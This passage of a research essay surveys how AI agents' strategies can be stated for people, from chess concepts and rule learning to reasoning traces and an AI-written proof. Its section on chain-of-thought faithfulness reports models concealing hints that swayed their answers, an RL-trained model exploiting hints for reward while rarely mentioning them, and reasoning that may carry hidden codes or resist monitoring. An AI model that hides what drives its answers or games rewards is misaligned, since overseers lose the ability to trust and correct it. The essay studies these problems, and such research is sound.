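Longer descriptions based only on the names helped it more, partly because o3 added concrete moves from its own knowledge of chess. This was risky, and in one puzzle o3 recommended an illegal queen capture.

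A description based on the tree tells the listener what to do in one position, and a listener could follow it without seeing why it works or recognising a similar chance in another game. Cui and colleagues, who conveyed strategies in words, didn't test whether listeners could apply them to other positions. The grandmaster study by Schut and colleagues did test whether players could apply the concepts they had learned to new positions, but it didn't put those concepts into words.

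A fuller test would be to describe an idea in general terms and then ask the listener to use it in new positions. Such descriptions are hard to write because they can easily be too specific or too vague. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) give the example that AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage. This is true of many games, but it doesn't tell a player when to give up a piece, or which one.

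The test would also need to control for the encouragement that any explanation provides. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a suitable design for teaching people about forks and pins. All learners see recommended moves. Some also receive useful explanations, some receive placebo explanations, and the rest receive none.

### When a correct explanation does harm

Several studies have met Michie's standard with *inductive logic programming*, a method that learns explicit rules from examples. In a 2018 experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* summarises, people couldn't reliably work out a concept from examples, but they could apply a definition that a program had learned from them.

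A correct rule can also make people play worse. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players claim cells on a group of islands and win by taking three on the same island or three with the same resource. A program learned winning rules, which the researchers turned into written and visual explanations.

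The same strategy can be easy or hard to carry out, depending on how the rule describes it. One rule for winning in two moves is to choose a move after which the player can win whatever the opponent replies. This rule is short, but the player has to imagine every reply. The program instead used the idea of a pair, two of a player's marks in a line whose third cell is empty. Its rule was to make a move that leaves the player with two pairs and the opponent with none, which the player can check by looking at the board.

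People given short rules that were easy to carry out did significantly better than people who learned on their own without an explanation. People given rules that were too complex, or that required too much looking ahead, did significantly worse. The difficulty of a description therefore includes the effort of applying it as well as understanding it.

The 2025 study by Ai and colleagues used language models to turn learned rules into explanations of how to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit. The best test in this task rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. Other language models rated the explanations above the hand-made templates from earlier studies, but people who studied the explanations did no better than people who learned on their own, either on circuits or on similar problems with water pipes and ordered lists. Shorter explanations by an expert did help, but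 only for learners who had started with better scores.

### Programs as descriptions

A program is more exact than prose, and a computer can run it. This means that researchers can check how well the description predicts an agent's choices without depending on a listener's skill. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, write chess strategies as logical rules. Their rule for a fork says roughly this:

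1. Move a piece from one square to another.
2. From its new square, the piece attacks an enemy piece.
3. It also attacks a second enemy piece, on a different square.

A rule's *coverage* is the share of positions in which it applies. Its *divergence* is the average difference, as judged by a chess engine, between its moves and those of the player it should imitate. Both measures are necessary. The fork rule is easy to read, but it applies in few positions and recommends every fork, even when the opponent can capture the attacking piece. When Stockfish judged the difference, rules learned from 1,297 moves by beginners imitated those players better than random moves did, but random play is a weak baseline.

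Krishnan and colleagues also trained a network to write small programs for an agent in a grid world. The programs use commands such as "move" and "turn left", with conditions such as "while the way ahead is clear". Such a program can express a subgoal and its end condition directly, much as an option does. The network matched or beat an earlier method on five of six tasks while trying far fewer programs, such as 59 instead of 3,627 on one task. But the researchers didn't test the rules or the programs on people, leaving that to future work.

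Some evidence suggests that people can use such descriptions. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (2021) describes a method that imitates a reinforcement-learning policy with logical rules and turns the rules into flowcharts in ordinary language. Earlier experiments had found that people understood the flowcharts easily and that using them could improve their planning. Larger policies may be harder to read. Early programs that learned chess endgames produced decision trees so complicated that, according to Ai and colleagues (2020), chess experts had trouble understanding them.

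### New words for machine concepts

If an agent's concept matches no human word, a new word might help. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people should coin words for machine concepts, as they do for their own new ideas. A familiar word can mislead people, because a network's "sentiment" feature may differ from what they mean by sentiment, while a new word reminds them that they still have to work out its meaning.

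Hewitt and colleagues accept that a longer description in existing words might work in place of a new word, but say it would be clumsy. Without the word "house", people could still describe a house every time they wanted to mention one, but they would find it harder to think of a houseboat. They also say that having a name for a concept isn't the same as understanding it. If Schut and colleagues had named the concept behind the bishop move, grandmasters could have discussed it more easily, but they would still have needed the examples to learn it.

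Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried the idea on Gemma-3-4B, a small language model. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent this word. Each training example paired a request containing the word with the kind of answer the word was meant to produce, such as a flattering answer or one a single sentence long. Across seven concepts, the new words moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way from its usual answers to those in the examples.

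The researchers then had the model explain each word, and replaced the word with its explanation to see if the effect was the same. Longer explanations moved the behaviour 83% of the way on average, but the first one-word synonym moved it only 25% of the way.

A description can work well for two language models but make no sense to a person. For example, Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant a single-sentence answer. Asking for "a lack answer" shortened Gemma's responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and cut the median response of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

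These experiments mostly taught human concepts to a machine, with people choosing what each word should mean. Teaching a machine's concept to people is harder, because nobody can adjust a person's understanding of one word by training them on 2,100 examples.

### Abstractions that people can't learn

The grandmasters failed to improve on five of the 13 concepts. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since each round had only four puzzles per concept. But even a concept that no player could ever learn could still be an abstraction, because the definitions of state abstractions and options don't mention people. A student network had already learned each of the five concepts from some positions and applied it to others, which suggests that the positions had something in common.

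Whether people can learn an abstraction also depends on what they already know. In chess, *zugzwang* is a position in which any move a player makes will harm them, though they would be safe if they could pass. Grandmasters use this idea routinely, but someone who doesn't know the rules can't use the description to choose a move. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because the best players are most likely to be able to learn an idea just beyond human knowledge.

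However, something that people can't explain isn't necessarily an alien abstraction. The deeper layers of the chess network that Lomasov and colleagues probed might contain useful concepts with no human name, or a large collection of special cases.

Researchers can test whether a network has an abstraction without a human learner. If it does, a description much simpler than the network should predict many of its choices in new positions, and changing the network activity that corresponds to the description should change those choices. The description could be a short program or a single vector, even if no person can understand it. If every accurate description has to be about as complicated as the network, it leaves out no detail and so isn't an abstraction, and people who can't learn it haven't failed to grasp one.

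## What agents' own reasoning and answers show

Most descriptions of strategy so far came from researchers, separate programs or outside language models. A more direct approach is to ask the agent. AlphaStar can't describe its strategy because it produces only game actions, but in principle DeepMind could have trained it to.

### A StarCraft player that answers questions

In a forum exchange, someone asked Paul Christiano whether AlphaStar would be nearly as good if it had also been learning to answer questions. Such an agent might be safer, but if it played worse, developers who wanted to win would have a reason not to build it. Christiano called this an empirical question, guessed that the answer was probably yes, and divided it in two:

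- Is there a policy that plays StarCraft and answers questions, but is only slightly larger than one that just plays? He thought this reasonably likely, because the agent would only have to answer questions about what it "already knows".
- Can training on both tasks find that policy in only slightly more time? He thought it probably could.

His uncertainty was mostly about what "know" means here. If AlphaStar is asked how many enemy bases it has seen, a trainer can easily check its reply against the replay. But if the network never kept a count, training it on such questions will teach it to count rather than to report what it already knew. Questions like "Why did you attack now?" are even harder because the replay doesn't contain the right answer. Trainers could use human commentary instead, but the network might then learn to say what a commentator would say, regardless of what led to the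 attack.

*Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (Das, Carnevale and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest experiment. The agent learned to explore a simulated room through reinforcement learning, without imitation, and earned a point for each object it visited. At the end of each 30-second episode, a second network received the agent's hidden state and a question, such as "What shape is the green object?", and gave a one-word answer. In most versions, training the second network did not change the agent, but in one version the agent also learned from the questions.

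| What the answers came from | Shape questions | Colour questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 4% | 10% | 29% |
| Plain RL agent | 4% | 10% | 31% |
| RL agent that also predicts future images | 72% | 81% | 60% |
| RL agent also trained on the answers | 96% | 81% | 63% |

All the agents explored well, including the one trained on the answers, which modestly supports Christiano's guess that an agent can learn to answer questions without losing much skill. The plain agent had visited every object, usually more than once, but even much larger decoders could not recover the answers from its hidden state. Training on the answers therefore taught the agent to remember shapes, rather than drawing out information the plain agent already stored. An AlphaStar trained to answer questions might likewise answer well about things the original never needed to track.

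The result from the agent that predicted future images is more encouraging, because its hidden state contained many of the answers even though it had no training on questions. However, the questions were about objects in a room, not about where the agent would go next or why.

Training an agent to explain things can also change what it learns. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) found that RL agents that also learned to predict explanations in language picked up relations and causes they otherwise struggled with. This helps performance, but it makes the agent's answers a poorer guide to how an agent without that training works.

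### Agents that write down their strategies

Language models don't need a separate system to answer questions. They usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and everything they write becomes part of their input. A written plan can therefore guide later steps, much as a plan in AlphaStar's hidden state could.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tracked how reinforcement learning (RL) changed the written reasoning of small models that solve puzzles by writing out possible moves. RL led them to consider more alternatives at each point, but they looked hardly any further ahead and still struggled with continuations of more than five moves. On harder puzzles, RL brought out correct moves that had been absent before, but it also made some wrong moves more likely.

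Other researchers have used RL to train models to state abstractions. In *RLAD*, Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write a short hint about a mathematics problem and another to solve the problem with the hint. In one example, the problem is to find the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple, and the hint is to describe each divisor by the exponents in its prime factorization.

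Since $2025 = 3^4 \times 5^2$, it has 15 divisors, and a set qualifies if at least one member contains the factor $3^4$ and at least one contains $5^2$. Of the $2^{15}$ possible sets, $2^{12}$ fail the condition on 3, $2^{10}$ fail the condition on 5, and $2^8$ fail both. That leaves

$$32{,}768 - 4{,}096 - 1{,}024 + 256 = 27{,}904$$

sets, so the probability is 109/128. The hint doesn't contain this calculation, but it makes the calculation easy to find.

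Qu and colleagues first trained the hint-writer to imitate hints by OpenAI's o4-mini that had improved another model's results. They then rewarded it for each hint according to the solver's average success with that hint. Because this reward could teach the hint-writer to include the answer, a separate model checked the hints for leaks. To keep the solver from learning to ignore hints, they included problems without hints in its training and gave no reward for solving them.

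| Accuracy on AIME 2025 | Without hints | With hints (average of four) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.8% | 36.3% |
| After ordinary RL | 37.9% | 34.9% |
| After RLAD | 38.0% | 42.5% |

On two other benchmarks, hints raised the RLAD model's accuracy by only about one percentage point. The paper's headline figure is a 44% improvement over ordinary RL on AIME 2025, but its table shows an improvement of about 12%. AIME has 30 problems a year, so a difference of 4.5 percentage points is between one and two problems.

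The hints also raised the accuracy of a different model, o4-mini, from 80.4% to 85.8%, although o4-mini had written the examples the hint-writer learned from. To see whether the solver followed its hints, Qu and colleagues had o4-mini compare 200 pairs of hints and solutions. Solutions matched the hint the solver had received more often than they matched an unrelated one. Solutions written from different hints also differed from one another more than solutions written without hints.

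So one short text shaped many later steps, as an upper level in a hierarchy should. But the designers built the two levels and assigned a model to each. When they trained a single model for both roles, it lost the ability to propose abstractions, which suggests that ordinary RL may not preserve a habit of stating strategies.

### A rulebook and a playbook

Wang, Wu and Xu (2025), in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, built a game-playing agent that writes down what it learns. The agent is a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which is given the available actions at the start but not the rules. After every five games, it revises a rulebook describing how the game works and a playbook of advice on how to win. It consults both when it plays. RL also trains the model itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise.

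The agent's success rate was 54% in Minesweeper, 97% in Frozen Lake (crossing a grid without falling into holes) and 84% in a Sokoban game with one box. The original model, given the true rules but no further training, had a success rate of 26% in Minesweeper and 79% in Frozen Lake. This comparison doesn't show how much the writing helped, because only the first agent was trained with RL. A better comparison would give a model the true rules and train it with the same RL.

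The ablations are more informative. In Minesweeper, an agent without a rulebook hardly improved, and one that never revised its first set of rules improved at first and then got worse. Wang and colleagues also tried an agent that chose actions without written reasoning. Its attempts from a given starting position either all succeeded or all failed, so there were no differences for GRPO to use. None of the main ablations removed only the playbook, the part that states strategy.

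In another test, the researchers trained the model on Frozen Lake, fixed its parameters, and let it play Minesweeper while it wrote new notes. It won 47% of games, close to the 54% won by the agent trained on Minesweeper. Much of what the model learned from RL therefore seems to be a general skill at working from notes and experience.

Some of the playbook is correct. For example, a person could immediately use the entry stating that if a revealed number equals the number of hidden cells around it, all those cells contain mines. But the published rulebook also states that a winning board has no hidden cells, which is false because the mines stay hidden. In a published example of its play, the agent correctly expects to win with the mines still covered, so an agent's notes can evidently be wrong about something it handles correctly in play.

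### Whether the reasoning names the real causes

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation *faithful* if it identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how those factors combine to produce the decision. This demanding standard resembles causal abstraction, but with sentences instead of variables. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) list three ways an explanation can fall short of it, each of which needs its own test.

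| How the text can mislead | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer, then writes reasons for it | Plant a hint that changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs the extra computation, but the words don't describe it | Damage or remove the text, and see whether performance falls as expected |
| The exact wording carries a hidden code | Reword the text, and see whether performance falls |

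The most common way to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer is to add a hint to the question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint such as a suggested answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model family and training method predicted it better than model size did. In earlier tests by Chen and colleagues, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

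These percentages depend on how strictly one judges an acknowledgement. Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The percentages also depend on whether one reads the private reasoning or the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the private reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer left it out. The reverse happened in only 0.5%. However, the study detected mentions by keyword, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it had any effect.

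Reinforcement learning can widen the gap between what a model does and what its reasoning reports. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues that Young describes, a model learned through RL to exploit hints to gain reward, but its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. The reward depended on the answer, so training changed the model's behaviour without rewarding it for describing the change.

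In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers edited models' reasoning to include an instruction to leave out an expected item, such as Einstein, and either a mild or an outrageous reason for doing so. As the title indicates, the inserted text affected the models' answers, but the models didn't disclose it when they later explained those answers.

Hint tests cover one planted factor at a time, usually in a multiple-choice question, and don't show whether the rest of the reasoning is accurate. *Position* (2026) describes a test that is more useful for judging strategies. Researchers take the factors that the model named as decisive in its reasoning, change them in a new prompt, and check whether its behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. If an agent wrote that it was attacking because the enemy had no anti-aircraft defences, it should hold back when those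 defences are present. This is nearly the same as the test for a statable abstraction, except that the agent writes the description. Davies and Bearman cite encouraging work of this kind by Mayne and colleagues, who tested 18 leading models and concluded that models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour.

### Which steps change the answer

Even if reasoning affects an answer, a reader may not be able to tell which parts of it do. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step. They stopped a model after every paragraph of its reasoning and had it continue from there 50 times. If $V_t$ is the proportion of continuations from just before step $t$ that reach the original answer, the importance of the step is

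$$A_t = V_{t+1} - V_t.$$

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the probability of its final answer didn't change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. Both sentences look like useful self-checks and resemble the planning phrases that other researchers have counted as signs of strategy.

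Only about 2% of steps changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Du and colleagues asked other language models to find these steps by reading the text, and scored them by average precision. Guessing would score about 0.02. Without training on the task, even the best model scored far below the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. The table shows the results for models trained on the task.

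| Reasoning that ended in | Trained judges | Highest achievable score |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 0.28–0.30 | About 0.6 |
| A correct answer | 0.07–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |

The judges were worst at finding the steps that led to success, which are the ones people would most like to learn from. They may have scored better on wrong answers partly because the decisive step is often the one that contains the answer, which makes it easy to spot.

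The measure picks out surprising steps, so a step with no measured importance may still be necessary. For example, when a model works through a logical expression, it might reach the right answer from any point because it would always write some version of the next step.

On easy school problems, many responses contained no step that changed the probability much, but on competition problems almost all contained at least one. This fits the main claim of *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), that a task's difficulty affects whether the written reasoning influences the answer. An agent's reasoning should therefore be most informative when the agent has to work something out.

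### Whether RL makes reasoning harder to read

Ordinary RL scores only the final answer, not how the reasoning reads. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that a model can therefore drift arbitrarily far from human language without losing any reward. The proof doesn't establish how far models usually drift. Supervised fine-tuning limits this drift because the model has to keep matching a fixed set of texts.

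Researchers trained three small models on school mathematics problems, five times with each method. Other language models then read part of a solution, without seeing the question, and guessed which answer it was leading to. The reasoning was considered more readable when the answer was easier to guess.

For Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, reasoning was harder to follow after RL than after fine-tuning, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, reasoning was about equally readable after either. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and much of its gain came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when RL has to find new behaviour, but stays readable when RL only sharpens existing behaviour.

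They also found that Llama and Gemma models from different RL runs had more trouble following one another's reasoning than fine-tuned models did. Each run seemed to produce its own habits of reasoning. If this holds for larger models, an agent's reasoning may be hardest for people to understand where RL has taught the agent something new.

The evidence for that is still limited, as it comes from three small models and one set of problems. The models also differ in more than how much they had already learned. Fine-tuning used tidy written solutions, which probably made the answers easier to guess.

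Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift always limits the reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning, so the theorem doesn't prove that the best reasoning must be unreadable. A model that wrote perfect English and always gave the right answer would count as having drifted without limit, because people sometimes answer wrongly. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that this still changes what the reasoning means, since the same words now lead to a different conclusion.

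Results from larger models are mixed. Sullivan and Koller cite a study by Jose (2025) in which removing illegible passages from models' reasoning made the models perform considerably worse, so text that looks like nonsense to people can still be useful to the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor. *R^3* (2026) compared a robot-control model's reasoning in 30 scenes before and after RL, and found that RL made the planning more explicit while the reasoning stayed well-formed.

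### Proofs as fully stated abstractions

A reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing anything about its author. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, including a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify.

In a unique game, each variable must receive one of a fixed number of colours. Each rule links two variables, so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by picking a colour for one variable, following the rules from there, and trying another colour if they conflict. The unique games conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which almost all the rules can hold at once from games in which hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

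When the goal is to divide a network into two groups and cut as many links as possible, a method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible result. The proof implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

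This is a strong example of a new abstraction put into words. The Lean version has to define every object completely enough for a program to check each step, so readers don't have to fill gaps with their own intuitions. If Moshkovitz is right, the model can't have copied the whole construction from human writing, though it may have combined ideas it found there.

It is harder to say which stage of training made this possible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its released model, credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. But the October proofs came from an unreleased model, which the announcement doesn't describe. OpenAI's other recent models learned by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, so this one probably did too. People outside the company can't tell what each stage contributed, because they have no version from before reinforcement learning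 to test on the same problem.

We can also learn little about the network from the proof it wrote. Unlike a chain of thought, the proof doesn't need to reflect how the model found the construction, because the construction works either way. The model may have represented the construction as a single idea and planned the proof around it, or it may have assembled the proof from many local steps, with the idea visible only at the end. Human proofs have the same limitation, since they usually leave out the failed attempts and the order in which the ideas came.

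A description of an agent's strategy should help a listener predict what the agent will do. This proof describes mathematics, so someone who understood every line still couldn't say what the model would try on the next problem. To connect the proof to the model's strategy, researchers could give the model new problems, some where the construction helps and others where it only seems to, and see whether it uses the construction only where it helps. They could also stop the model at different points in its reasoning, as Du and colleagues did, to find out when the construction began to affect the result.

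People can't necessarily learn from a proof that a computer can check. Lean confirms that each step follows, but it doesn't identify the idea that makes the proof work. A good test of whether people have learned that idea would be whether mathematicians who study the proof can use the construction to solve other problems without the model's help.
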